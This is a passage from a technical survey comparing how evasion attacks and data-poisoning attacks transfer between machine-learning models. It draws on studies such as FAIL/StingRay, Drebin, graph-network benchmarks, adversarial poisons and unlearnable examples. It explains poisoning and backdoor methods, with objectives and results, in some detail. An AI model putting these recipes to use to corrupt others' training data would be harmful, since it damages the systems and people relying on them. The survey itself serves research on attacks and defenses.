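An attacker may not know the victim's parameters, and may lack other information too. Companies that sell malware detectors, for example, often rely on keeping secret which properties of a file they examine, rather than which learning algorithm they use. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) limited the attacker in four ways and tested both an evasion attack and a targeted poisoning attack under each limit.

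FAIL stands for features, algorithm, instances and leverage. Features are the parts of an input, such as pixels, and an attacker who knows only some of them has to train the surrogate on incomplete inputs. Algorithm covers the victim's architecture and training method, and instances are the training examples the attacker has. Leverage is the share of the features that the attacker can change. It limits control rather than knowledge, since an attacker may know the victim completely and still be unable to alter, for example, a watermarked border.

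### How the two attacks work

The evasion attack was JSMA, an existing method for making a network predict a chosen wrong label. It computes how much each pixel affects the network's scores, changes the pair that most favors the wrong label, and repeats. The victim was a small convolutional network with about 99% validation accuracy, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits.

For poisoning, Suciu and colleagues designed their own attack, StingRay, and tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Suppose the attacker wants the network to label one photograph of a dog, the target $t$, as a cat. The attacker picks cat pictures that the surrogate already represents similarly to the dog, and alters a few pixels in each to bring it closer still. To choose the pixels, StingRay uses the derivative

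$$S_t(x)[j]=\frac{\partial\,\|H_3(t)-H_3(x)\|}{\partial x_j},$$

where $H_3$ is the output of the network's third hidden layer and $x_j$ is one pixel of the cat picture. The altered pictures still look like cats and keep that label. Further training on them teaches the network to answer "cat" for the region of its third layer where the dog also lies.

StingRay applies an evasion method to training images, but uses a distance inside the network instead of the score for a wrong label. It never computes a poisoning gradient. Transfer depends mainly on whether images represented as similar in the surrogate are also represented as similar in the victim, so the attack is more directly relevant to shared features than to the alignment of poisoning gradients.

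### Results on images

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first on the attacker's surrogate and then on the victim. The victim percentages are of all attacks, including those that failed on the surrogate.

| Limit on the attacker | Evasion: surrogate | Evasion: victim | Poisoning: surrogate | Poisoning: victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 80 | 78 | 74 |
| Wide frame of pixels unknown | 67 | 3 | 87 | 67 |
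| Narrow frame of pixels unknown | 86 | 7 | 84 | 74 |
| Surrogate has one hidden layer fewer | 99 | 10 | 83 | 68 |
| Surrogate has half the neurons in its fully connected layers | 82 | 20 | 75 | 72 |
| 70% of the training images known | 93 | 18 | 73 | 76 |
| 80% known, plus other images (45,000 in all) | 90 | 18 | 82 | 74 |
| 80% known, plus other images (50,000 in all) | 96 | 19 | 70 | 68 |
| Small central area changeable | 80 | 4 | 80 | 72 |
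| Medium central area changeable | 80 | 34 | 80 | 76 |
| Large central area changeable | 80 | 80 | 83 | 79 |

(The frames were six and three pixels wide. The paper gives 32% and 62% as the shares of pixels removed from the digits, but these match the shares left after the two cuts, so the table treats them that way.)

Every gap in the attacker's knowledge sharply reduced the evasion attack's success. Even when the attacker's surrogate had the victim's architecture and was trained on 70% of the victim's images, success against the victim fell from 80% to 18%, although 93% of the attacks worked on the surrogate. Poisoning success stayed between 67% and 76% regardless of what the attacker didn't know.

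Each figure comes from 100 attacks, so chance alone could move a rate of 74% by about nine points either way. The experiment therefore can't distinguish any of the poisoning results, including the 79% for a large changeable area, from the result with full knowledge. Suciu and colleagues think that limited leverage made the poisons more effective, but the difference is too small to show it. The drop in evasion's success rate is much too large to be due to chance.

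### The opposite result on malware

The other victim was Drebin, a linear SVM that labels Android apps as malicious or benign from 545,333 features, such as the permissions an app requests. The target was a malicious app, and the poisons were benign apps to which the attacker added about ten of the target's features. When the attacker had full knowledge, 50% of 1,717 attacks succeeded.

Hiding features from the attacker made the attack nearly useless against the victim. When the surrogate had 60% of the features, 77% of the attacks worked on the surrogate, but only 12% worked on both the surrogate and the victim. With 20% of the features, the figures were 79% and 3%. If the attacker had also launched the attacks that failed on the surrogate, the success rates against the victim would have risen only to 13% and 5%.

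Suciu and colleagues attribute this to the surrogate being a poor approximation of the victim, which could happen in a linear model. Suppose the target's malware score is the sum of ten equal weights of 0.1, and the attacker knows about six of the features. Poisons that push those six weights to zero leave the victim's score at 0.4, which may still be enough to flag the app. The surrogate, which lacks the other four features, gives a score of zero, so the attacker believes the attack has succeeded. Missing the border pixels may matter less for an image network, because pixels near the edge carry less information about what is in the picture.

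Other limits on the attacker mattered less. With a different training algorithm for the surrogate, 42% of all attacks worked on the victim. With the wrong regularization strength, 48% did, so this mismatch hardly mattered here, although it had greatly reduced transfer for SVMs on the digits. When the attacker could change only the features listed in an app's manifest file, about 40% of all features, the success rate fell to 32%.

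### What only poisoning depends on

Success also seemed to depend on which clean examples the victim trained on. Fewer of the attacks that had worked on the surrogate also worked on the victim when the attacker had 50,000 images (62% of all attempts) than when they had 45,000 (69%). Both sets contained 80% of the victim's images, but the larger one contained more images that the victim had never seen. Suciu and colleagues suggest that a poison works better when the victim also trains on the clean picture from which the attacker made it. A clean cat picture already makes the model more likely to label the region around it "cat", so the poison only has to extend that effect to the dog.

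On the images, a gap of seven attacks in a hundred is weak evidence for this. The malware results are stronger evidence. An attacker with 8,514 of the victim's own training apps succeeded in 27% of cases, and one with the same number of other apps from the same source succeeded in 21%, again counting only attacks that had worked on the surrogate. With 1,717 attacks, the difference is unlikely to be chance, but the experiment can't show that the missing clean apps caused it, because the two surrogates were also trained on different data. Evasion doesn't have this dependence, because the victim's parameters are already fixed.

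The poisoning results also varied when the attacker knew everything. In white-box evasion the two success rates are equal by definition. In the white-box poisoning experiment on images, 78 attacks worked on the attacker's copy and 74 on the victim, but only 70 worked on both. So 12 of the 100 attacks had different outcomes in two runs of what was supposed to be the same training. Suciu and colleagues traced this to the software, which didn't always process the examples in the same order. The linear malware detector showed no such variation, with 50% in both places, as one would expect of a model whose training loss has a single minimum. (Training runs of deep networks can differ much more than this when their starting points differ too.)

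### How far the comparison can be trusted

The two image experiments don't establish that poisons transfer better than adversarial examples, because they differ in nearly everything except the limits on the attacker. One used digits and a network that was almost always right, and the other used photographs and a network with a validation accuracy of 78%. StingRay also aimed for the wrong label that the attacker's network already ranked second most likely, which is about the easiest target available.

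JSMA may understate how well evasion attacks transfer. It aims for a particular wrong label and tries to change few pixels, and Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that requiring a particular label sharply reduces transfer. Suciu and colleagues note that Papernot and colleagues reported over 80% success against an unknown victim. They attribute the difference to how Papernot and colleagues augmented the surrogate's training data, which made the surrogate a closer copy of the victim.

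The largest difference is in how the poison reached the network. The attack updated an image victim that was already trained, rather than training it from scratch on a poisoned data set. It used batches of 32 images, of which 4, 16 or all 32 were poisons. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) objects that this much control over every batch "may be unrealistic in practice". Two of its co-authors, Suciu and Dumitraș, had also worked on StingRay. When poisons are among the last images a network trains on, and make up at least an eighth of each batch, they have a strong effect that later training can't undo. That could make transfer look easy even if the surrogate's measure of similarity is only roughly right. The side effects fit this reading. The poisoned networks kept about 95% to 97% of their accuracy, and in the white-box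 attack the errors were on other images that resembled the target.

The malware detector was trained from scratch, with poisons making up at most 0.5% of the training set. This is closer to what a real attacker could hope for, and the success rates were lower. But the model was linear and the inputs weren't images, so we can't attribute the lower rates to the training procedure. The experiments also didn't include an evasion attack on the detector, so they don't show which kind of attack is weakened more when features are hidden from the attacker.

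Later work gives another reason not to generalize from one set-up. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that the success rate of a different targeted attack fell from 92% to 51% when the victim used a more common optimizer and ordinary data augmentation, two changes unrelated to what the attacker knows.

### What the smaller surrogates show

According to the capacity explanation, simpler surrogates give better attacks. The two surrogates with a different architecture may offer a test of this, because both were smaller than the victim. The fair comparison is with surrogates of the victim's own size trained on partly different data, since the white-box attack, which succeeded 80% of the time for evasion, involves no transfer. Evasion attacks from these full-sized surrogates succeeded 18% or 19% of the time. Attacks from the narrower network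 were no worse, at 20%, and those from the network with fewer layers may have been somewhat worse, at 10%. For poisoning, attacks from the smaller surrogates succeeded 68% and 72% of the time, and those from the full-sized ones between 68% and 76%.

So making the surrogate smaller didn't help either attack. This is slight evidence against a rule of choosing small surrogates, but almost no evidence about smooth ones, because removing a layer is not the same as regularizing. Suciu and colleagues didn't vary the image networks' regularization, try a surrogate larger than the victim, or measure how closely any gradients aligned.

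### Matched tests on graphs

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022) noted that few works study evasion and poisoning together. The closest matched tests come from graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, using each node's features and those of its neighbors. An attacker who adds or removes a link can test the same change on the trained victim (evasion) and on a victim retrained on the altered graph (poisoning). *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018) ran both tests with an attack called Nettack and found that changes built on a surrogate model still worked on other models after retraining.

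Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, using the same target, surrogate and number of changes for evasion and poisoning. The surrogate was always a GCN, a standard graph network. With one changed link, Nettack made undefended victims misclassify 27.8% of the targets without retraining (evasion) and 32.5% after retraining (poisoning), averaged over three citation graphs and four architectures. The table gives both percentages for three of the architectures.

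| Victim | Cora (2,708 nodes) | CiteSeer (3,327 nodes) | PubMed (19,717 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 29.6 → 33.5 | 28.1 → 36.4 | 33.7 → 34.1 |
| GIN | 26.5 → 34.1 | 21.1 → 34.9 | 33.6 → 32.0 |
| GraphSAGE | 22.0 → 27.1 | 22.3 → 24.9 | 24.4 → 23.7 |

Retraining didn't undo the attack, even when the victim's architecture differed from the surrogate's. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) had called poisoning the harder setting because retraining adds uncertainty for the attacker, but in these results that uncertainty did little to hinder the attacker.

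This comparison still doesn't fully separate evasion from poisoning, because the altered link is present when the retrained victim classifies the target. The attack can therefore succeed the same way it did before retraining, and only the increase in success after retraining could be due to poisoning. That increase appears on the two small graphs but not on PubMed, which makes sense if one link matters less to training when there is more data.

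Even the increase may be partly an artifact of how Ngo and colleagues chose their targets. The original victim had classified all of them correctly, including ten that it only just got right, so a second training run would probably get some wrong without any attack. The same caution applies to their most striking result, for a defended model called RUNG. On two graphs where linked nodes often belong to different classes, RUNG's average misclassification rate rose from under 2% without retraining to between 12% and 14% with it. Also measuring a victim retrained on the unaltered graph would show how much of that rise the attacker caused.

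## Adversarial examples used as training data

An attacker can also put adversarial examples into the training set and leave the test images unchanged. Unlike the graph attacks, this attack can only work through training, because the victim model is never tested on a perturbed image. Explanations of evasion transfer are most likely to apply here, because the attacker makes the poison exactly as they would make adversarial examples for an evasion attack.

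### Pictures with the wrong labels

The idea comes from the relabeled adversarial examples that Ilyas and colleagues also used to compare architectures. They made these examples mainly to show that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help classify ordinary images. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they picked a target class, added a small perturbation that made a standard network choose that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the resulting images look mislabeled, such as a dog with the label "cat". Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network from scratch only on these images and tested it on clean, correctly labeled ones.

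With target classes chosen at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the clean test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. It should have learned nothing useful if the perturbations were meaningless noise.

But even when the new labels are random, the attack can make robust features slightly informative about them. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a single robust feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can shift by 0.1. If the labels are random, with "cat" coded as 1 and "dog" as −1, the average of label times feature is 0 before the attack. Afterward it is 0.1, because the attacker always pushes the feature toward the new label. A network can learn from this weak correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such leaks explain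 at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy.

A second version of the experiment closes the loophole by giving every class a fixed wrong label. In the example, every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat", so the average is −1 before the attack and −0.9 after it. The visible features now strongly predict the wrong class, so a network that relied on them would do worse than guessing on the clean test images. The new network still classified 43.7% of them correctly, so it must have learned from the perturbations, even though each picture also contained a clearly visible animal or vehicle that predicted the training label.

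### The same pictures with the right labels

Nakkiran pointed out that this result implies a poisoning attack. Suppose the attacker alters each training image to push it toward the next class in the list. If the labels also move to the next class, as in the experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, the network learns to connect each faint pattern with the class it really belongs to. If the labels stay as they were, the network learns the same patterns but connects each one with the class one place earlier in the list. Every training image still looks normal and has its correct label. Nakkiran calculated from the 43.7% above that a poisoned network would give the shifted answer on 43.7% of clean images.

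Two years later, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, built such an attack and found it much stronger than that. They had in mind a company that wants to publish its users' photographs without letting anyone else train on them, so their attacker may alter every training image. Instead of including the victim's training in the optimization, they trained a surrogate on clean data, fixed its parameters $\hat w$, and looked for perturbations that solve

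$$\max_{\delta}\;\sum_i \ell(y_i,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,\hat w),$$

with each pixel allowed to move by at most 8/255. This is an ordinary evasion attack on the whole training set. It needs the surrogate's input gradient and nothing else, and in particular no poisoning gradient. The perturbed images kept their original labels, and victims with new random starting points trained on them.

The surrogate was a ResNet-18. The table shows the victims' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images.

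| Victim | Clean training data | Poisoned, limit 4/255 | Poisoned, limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 92.24% | 52.97% | 10.98% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 6.25% |
| GoogLeNet | 94.68% | 41.06% | 7.03% |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.90% | 42.91% | 7.16% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.31% | 33.99% | 6.11% |

A ResNet-18 trained on images with random noise within the 8/255 limit still reached 90.52% accuracy, so altering the images isn't enough by itself to lower accuracy sharply. Error-minimizing noise, the strongest earlier poison in the comparison, reduced accuracy to 19.85%.

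Four of the five victim networks scored below the 10% accuracy expected from guessing, so they must have learned something systematically wrong. They still fitted their training data well. The poisoned ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of its training pictures but correctly classified only 6.16% of their clean originals.

To find out what the victims had learned, Fowl and colleagues used a class-targeted version of the attack, which pushes all images of one class toward the same wrong class. The victims then confused the same pairs of classes as the surrogate, but in the opposite direction. If the attack makes the surrogate classify dogs as cats, the victim trains on images that contain cat patterns but are labeled "dog", and later classifies clean images of cats as dogs.

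They also repeated the relabeling experiment, using the surrogate's wrong predictions as labels for the poisoned images. The ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when the labels were the surrogate's class probabilities, and to 78.98% when they were its most likely class. The images were the same as before, so the poison can't have worked by destroying the information in them.

Another test used relabeled, class-targeted images with all the pictures of cats removed. For each image, the attack had targeted the class three places along the list, so the pictures labeled "cat" were of airplanes. A network trained on this set could still recognize clean photographs of cats. It failed on frogs because the removed cat pictures were the only ones labeled "frog". It tended to call frogs trucks, which was the label on the frog pictures, so the visible objects had some effect too.

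To test how much a new network learns from the labels of the relabeled images, which are the surrogate's own predictions, Fowl and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers labeled by the CIFAR-10 surrogate. These networks reached 30% to 41% on CIFAR-10, depending on the architecture. That is well short of 79% but three or four times the rate of guessing, so some of the recovered accuracy may come from the labels. Eric Wallace had already objected that the original experiment was a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is close to their own view. If a network calls green pictures "frog", a second network trained on its predictions learns to associate green with frogs, and this helps on real frogs only because the association holds in real data.

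The objection matters less for poisoning than it seems to, because the poisoned images keep their original, correct labels. The surrogate can therefore influence the victim only through the perturbations.

The results on defenses also fit the feature account. Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, so it should largely protect a victim from a poison made of them. A victim trained this way on class-targeted poisons reached 83.01% accuracy, while none of the other defenses that Fowl and colleagues tried, including smoothing the images, blending them and adding noise to the parameter gradients, got above 25%.

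### Fooling the surrogate is not enough

The account fits the results less well on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A ResNet-18 trained on clean data reached 66.56% accuracy. Untargeted perturbations, which push each image away from its correct class, lowered this to 36.63%, while class-targeted ones lowered it to 1.45%. Even when limited to 4/255, class-targeted perturbations lowered accuracy to 3.57%.

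The evasion formula implies the opposite ranking. An untargeted attack moves an image in the direction that most increases the surrogate's loss, which should also do the most damage to a victim with a similar input gradient. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push images into relatively few classes. Suppose images of hens, foxes, buses and 97 other classes all move toward "ostrich". The ostrich pattern then appears under 100 labels, so a network that detects it perfectly can still guess the correct label only about one time in a hundred. Training therefore does little to make the network use the pattern, whereas if only the hens moved toward "ostrich", the pattern would predict the label every time.

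So the victim must be able to learn a poison's pattern, as in evasion, but the pattern must also predict a label consistently across the training set. The attacker can't judge that consistency from the surrogate's error on any single image. This second condition matters even on CIFAR-10, where the untargeted attack was unstable. Some sets of perturbations were much weaker than others, depending on the random starting point, and the untargeted figures above come from one of the better sets. With a limit of 4/255, the class-targeted attack left the ResNet-18 at 23.79%, compared with 40.14% for the untargeted one.

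Longer attacks also made stronger poisons. Victim accuracy was 16.53% with poisons made in 50 gradient steps and 6.25% with poisons made in 250. In Nakkiran's experiments, ten steps were enough to fool a ResNet-18 on 99.6% of CIFAR-10 images under the same pixel limit. The later steps therefore probably did little to change the surrogate's predictions and mainly made the pattern stronger.

Results from different surrogates give mixed evidence about the other explanations. Poisons built on a ResNet-18 were the most effective against all five victims. They reduced a VGG19's accuracy to 10.98%, compared with 20.88% for poisons built on another VGG19, so the surrogate clearly didn't need to match the victim's architecture. The untargeted attack is unstable, however, so small differences between surrogates are weak evidence.

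An adversarially trained surrogate, however, made a very poor poison, and its victims kept between 77.70% and 85.58% accuracy. In evasion, such surrogates often give the attacks that transfer best, and one explanation is that they are smoother, but that rule did not hold here. Fowl and colleagues think that a robust surrogate relies on different, less fragile features. A finding by Crawford and colleagues (2026) helps explain why the poison was so weak. Attacks on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network needed a limit of about 32/255, four times what this poison could use, before they substantially changed features of the data. But Fowl and colleagues tried only one robust surrogate, and slight adversarial training, which had worked best in evasion, might still help a poison.

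### What a little clean data does

The poison also loses nearly all its effect when some of the victim's training data is clean. The table compares victims trained only on the clean part of a data set with victims trained on the whole set, where the remaining images are poisoned.

| Clean share | CIFAR-10, clean part alone | CIFAR-10, with poisons | ImageNet, clean part alone | ImageNet, with poisons |
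|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

In the top row, nine in ten training images are poisons, and the victim does slightly better with them than with the clean images alone. A company that wants its photographs to be useless to others nearly succeeds, since anyone who collects them gains about three points at most. An attacker who wants to ruin the victim fails, because even 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images were enough to prevent the damage from 45,000 poisons.

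A likely reason is that the visible features match the labels in both the poisoned and the clean images, while the faint patterns match them only in the clean ones. The cat pattern appears with the label "dog" on poisoned images and with the label "cat" on clean ones. To fit all the images using the pattern, a network would also have to distinguish poisoned images from clean ones, and it is easier to learn what a cat looks like. Fowl and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

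Their experiment on faces suggests that the overall share of clean data isn't what matters. They poisoned the training photographs of 50 people and combined them with clean photographs of 10,525 others. Accuracy on the 50 fell from 86% to 8%, even though nearly all the training data was clean. The victim model had no clean training photographs of those 50 people, so nothing corrected the false pattern.

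Poisoning can fail even when the surrogate and the victim share every non-robust feature, if the victim's training set also contains clean pictures of the same classes. Evasion has no counterpart to this effect, and the explanations of evasion transfer don't account for it because they compare two models that are already trained.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

To build the adversarial examples that don't transfer, Nakkiran attacked one ResNet-18 while using ten others, trained on the same data from different starting points, to keep the attack from generalizing. For an image with correct class $y$ and target class $t$, the attack looks for a nearby image $x'$ that minimizes

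$$\ell(t,x',w)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\ell(y,x',w_i).$$

The first term rewards fooling the attacked network, whose parameters are $w$. The second penalizes any change that also fools the other ten networks, as a real feature of the target class would. Nakkiran then repeated the relabeling experiment, using the next class in the list as the target.

| | Standard attack | Non-transferring attack |
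|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Network trained on the examples gives the correct class of clean images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Network trained on the examples gives the next class in the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on the non-transferring examples ignored the perturbations and learned to predict the class one place after the visible object's class in the list. With the standard attack, the visible objects and the faint patterns both affected the network's predictions, which followed the objects more often than the patterns. When Nakkiran limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, the predictions followed the patterns more often, 33.2% of the time compared with 27.3% for the objects.

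We can use the same results to work out how these images would act as poisons. Moving every training label back one place gives the images their correct labels again and moves the network's predictions back one place too. The last row of the table then gives the accuracy of a poisoned victim, which would be 75.9% with the non-transferring perturbations and 40.4% with the standard ones. Both attacks fool the surrogate almost every time, so the difference must come from whether the perturbations contain something that other networks can learn. Nakkiran's counterexample to the general claim about adversarial examples is therefore also some of the best evidence that shared features explain this kind of poisoning.

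Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can exist where the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can solve this robustly. But after a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training images, including the mislabeled ones, tiny perturbations changed its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data, and became vulnerable by fitting the wrong labels.

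Engstrom and colleagues accepted all of this and added that the non-transferring examples fit their own trend, in which attacks transfer better when other networks can learn more from them. Crawford and colleagues have since reproduced both the original relabeling experiment and Nakkiran's failed version of it. They expect real adversarial examples to lie on a spectrum between the two kinds, with some useful features present even in the examples designed to have none. The main open question on this point is how common each kind is.

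### Whether the features are real

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. A pattern can help a network predict labels without capturing anything important about the image. In a backdoor attack, for example, a meaningless mark predicts the label because the attacker added it. They argued that a real feature should be useful under many training methods, and tested this with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. Masked image modeling trains it to fill in hidden patches. Diffusion models learn to remove noise.

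Li and colleagues made their training data with another construction from Ilyas and colleagues. For each labeled picture, it changes an unrelated picture until a trained network represents the two similarly, then gives the changed picture the same label. Using an ordinary network produces images whose only useful features are supposed to be non-robust, while using an adversarially trained network produces images with robust features. Li and colleagues trained on each set with all four methods, including ordinary supervised learning, and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier using the resulting representation. They divided this by the accuracy after training on natural images, so a score of 1 means no loss.

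On CIFAR-10, robust features scored at least 0.791 under every training method, while non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. Under contrastive learning, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features scored 0.433. Non-robust features were much more useful under supervised learning, and Li and colleagues conclude that they are shortcuts specific to a training method. Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised networks with different architectures, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNet-50s.

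This doesn't undermine the explanation of Fowl and colleagues' results. All their victims were supervised classifiers, and the poison works as long as such classifiers learn the same patterns, whatever those patterns are called. The non-robust images were also made with a supervised network, so their suiting supervised learning best is not very surprising. But Li and colleagues also tried non-robust features taken from the other methods, and those didn't carry over either.

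The objection does limit the range of victims. The explanation predicts success against any victim that learns the surrogate's patterns, and similar training methods seem to predict this better than similar architectures. This fits well with Liu, Backes and Zhang's finding that availability poisons weaken when the victim uses a different learning algorithm.

A related claim by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They reported that ordinary training on images containing only robust features produces fairly robust networks, which would mean that adversarial examples are caused mostly by the data. Li and colleagues found little robustness in such networks when they used a stronger attack. In Crawford and colleagues' 2026 reproduction, an adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of images correctly under attack, while a network given ordinary training on the images meant to contain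 only robust features got 2.0% right. The reproduction also found that those images still contain non-robust features, which would explain the gap. Nobody seems to have a reliable way to separate the two kinds of feature in real photographs. The poisoning results don't require that separation, but experiments that depend on it deserve some caution.

### Why a network can learn from perturbations

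It is still odd that a faint perturbation can teach a network what a cat looks like. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out how this happens in a network with one hidden layer and two classes, labeled $+1$ and $-1$. They assumed that the training images $x_n$ are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the product $x_n^\top x_k$ of any two different images is close to zero. An earlier theorem then says that, after long enough training, the network classifies an input $z$ by the sign of

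$$F(z)=\sum_n \lambda_n y_n\,x_n^\top z,$$

where the weights $\lambda_n$ are positive. In other words, the network compares $z$ with every training image and adds up the similarities, with a plus for one class and a minus for the other.

An attacker who wants to push an image toward the label $t_n$ follows the gradient of $F$, which is the same everywhere. The perturbation is

$$\delta_n=\varepsilon\,t_n v,\qquad v=\frac{\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k}{\big\|\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\big\|}.$$

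Every perturbation combines all the training images, adding those from one class and subtracting those from the other. With thousands of images combined, the result looks like noise, but it contains what the network learned from them.

Now train a new network on the perturbed images with the labels $t_n$. If these images are nearly orthogonal too, the theorem applies again, and the new network classifies by the sign of

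$$F_{\text{new}}(z)=\frac{\sum_n\lambda'_n t_n\,x_n^\top z}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}+\varepsilon\,\frac{F(z)}{\big\|\sum_n\lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|},$$

where $\lambda'_n$ are the new weights. The first term comes from the visible images and their wrong labels. The second is the original classifier, which has come back through the perturbations. When the labels are random, the contributions to the first term largely cancel. For a test image that resembles many training images slightly, the first term is at most of order $d/N$, where $d$ is the number of pixels and $N$ the number of images, while the second is of order $d/\sqrt N$. With enough images the second term wins, and the new network agrees with the old one. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training images and hardly resemble the rest.

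The same reasoning extends to poisons that keep their correct labels. Suppose the training images are exactly orthogonal and equally long, so that all the weights equal some $\lambda$. Each image then lies at the same distance $r$ from the surrogate's boundary, and a perturbation of length $2r$ moves it to its mirror image on the other side. Mirroring changes no lengths or angles, so the theorem still holds for the poisoned images, and the victim's score is

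$$\sum_n\lambda y_n\,(x_n-2r\,y_n v)^\top z=F(z)-2F(z)=-F(z).$$

The victim and the surrogate give opposite answers on every clean input, although all the victim's training labels are correct. The distance $r$ is the length of an image divided by $\sqrt N$, so with 50,000 images the perturbation is less than 1% as long as the image. Real photographs are far from orthogonal, so these numbers wouldn't apply to them, but the example shows how a small, consistent change can outweigh everything visible in the images.

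Kumano and colleagues also tested the theory on real images, with mixed results. A deeper network trained on perturbed CIFAR-10 images with random target labels correctly classified 77.1% of clean images, or 54.9% when the perturbations were confined to a few pixels. When they added the perturbations to random noise instead of real images, networks classified handwritten digits with about 30% accuracy but learned nothing about CIFAR-10. Kumano and colleagues suggest that noise may be too unlike natural photographs for the network to extract features that carry over to real images.

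The theory's main weakness is that it requires perturbations much smaller than those commonly used. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes that limit and the assumption of orthogonal images, and allows any training time. It again finds that the perturbation points along a weighted sum of the training images, plus a small remainder. However, its proof requires a network so wide that its parameters barely move during training, and it guarantees agreement between the two networks only on inputs far enough from certain boundaries. The proof doesn't cover networks like the ResNets in the poisoning experiments, whose internal features generally change substantially during training.

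## Perturbations that spoil training without fooling a trained model

Fowl and colleagues' poisons were adversarial examples, which fool trained networks, and they also ruined the networks that trained on them. This leaves open whether a poison must fool trained networks in order to spoil training. If poisons transfer because they exploit the same weaknesses as evasion attacks, noise that doesn't fool trained networks should be harmless in training. Several kinds of noise test this prediction. Researchers developed most of them to protect published photographs, as Fowl and colleagues did with their poisons, and they call the altered pictures unlearnable examples.

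### Noise that lowers the loss

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, turned the evasion attack around. An adversarial example raises the surrogate's loss, and their error-minimizing noise lowers it. The attacker solves

$$\min_{w}\;\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i \ell(y_i,\,x_i+\delta_i,\,w),$$

where each pixel may move by at most 8/255 and the labels stay correct. The surrogate, a ResNet-18, starts untrained and trains for a few steps on the perturbed images. The attacker then holds its parameters fixed and moves each image a few steps down the input gradient. The two phases alternate until the surrogate makes almost no errors on the perturbed images. The training phases have to be short, presumably because a surrogate with time to learn the photographs themselves would have a low loss without any noise.

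An example whose loss is already near zero barely contributes to the parameter gradient, so the victim should learn almost nothing from it. Huang and colleagues also made a version that adds one shared pattern to every image of a class. The noise can come from a different dataset than the one it protects. When they built class patterns on ImageNet and added them to CIFAR-10 images of similar classes, victim models with three architectures fell to around 10% accuracy.

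### Patterns made without a surrogate

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, generated noise without a surrogate model. For each class, their algorithm picks a random corner of a high-dimensional cube and scatters points around it, one for each image. It then expands each coordinate of a point into an eight-by-eight-pixel patch and scales the result down until it is hardly visible. A flat boundary can separate the noise of any two classes. The algorithm doesn't use a network or the content of the images, and it takes under three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing noise.

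The table shows the victims' accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images. The surrogate for the error-minimizing noise was always a ResNet-18.

| Victim | Clean training data | Error-minimizing, one pattern per image | Error-minimizing, one pattern per class | Synthetic patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 91.3% | 29.0% | 16.9% | 28.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.8% | 19.9% | 16.4% | 13.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 18.9% | 13.5% | 14.9% |
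| DenseNet-121 | 95.0% | 20.3% | 14.7% | 10.6% |

When Yu and colleagues generated the same kind of noise pixel by pixel instead of in patches, victim models trained with ordinary random cropping and flipping still reached high accuracy.

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, used a less obvious pattern. In autoregressive noise, each pixel is a weighted sum of the eight pixels before it in a small window that slides over the image:

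$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_8x_{t-8}.$$

The noise starts from random values, so every image gets a different pattern, but all images of a class share the same weights $\beta$ (one set for each color channel). A filter that computes the right-hand side and subtracts $x_t$ outputs exactly zero on noise from its own class. Convolutional networks consist largely of sliding filters like this one, and a three-layer network with hand-set weights can classify the noise perfectly.

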